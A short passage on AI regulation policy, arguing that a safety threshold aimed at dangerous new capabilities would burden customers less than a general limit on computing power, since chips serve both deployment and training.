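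A safety threshold would hurt customers less than a general limit on computing. It would delay the most dangerous new abilities but leave companies free to compete on the price and quality of the models they already sell. A small, cheap model for repetitive work would probably never reach the threshold. A general limit could make AI scarcer and more expensive for everyone, because companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models.
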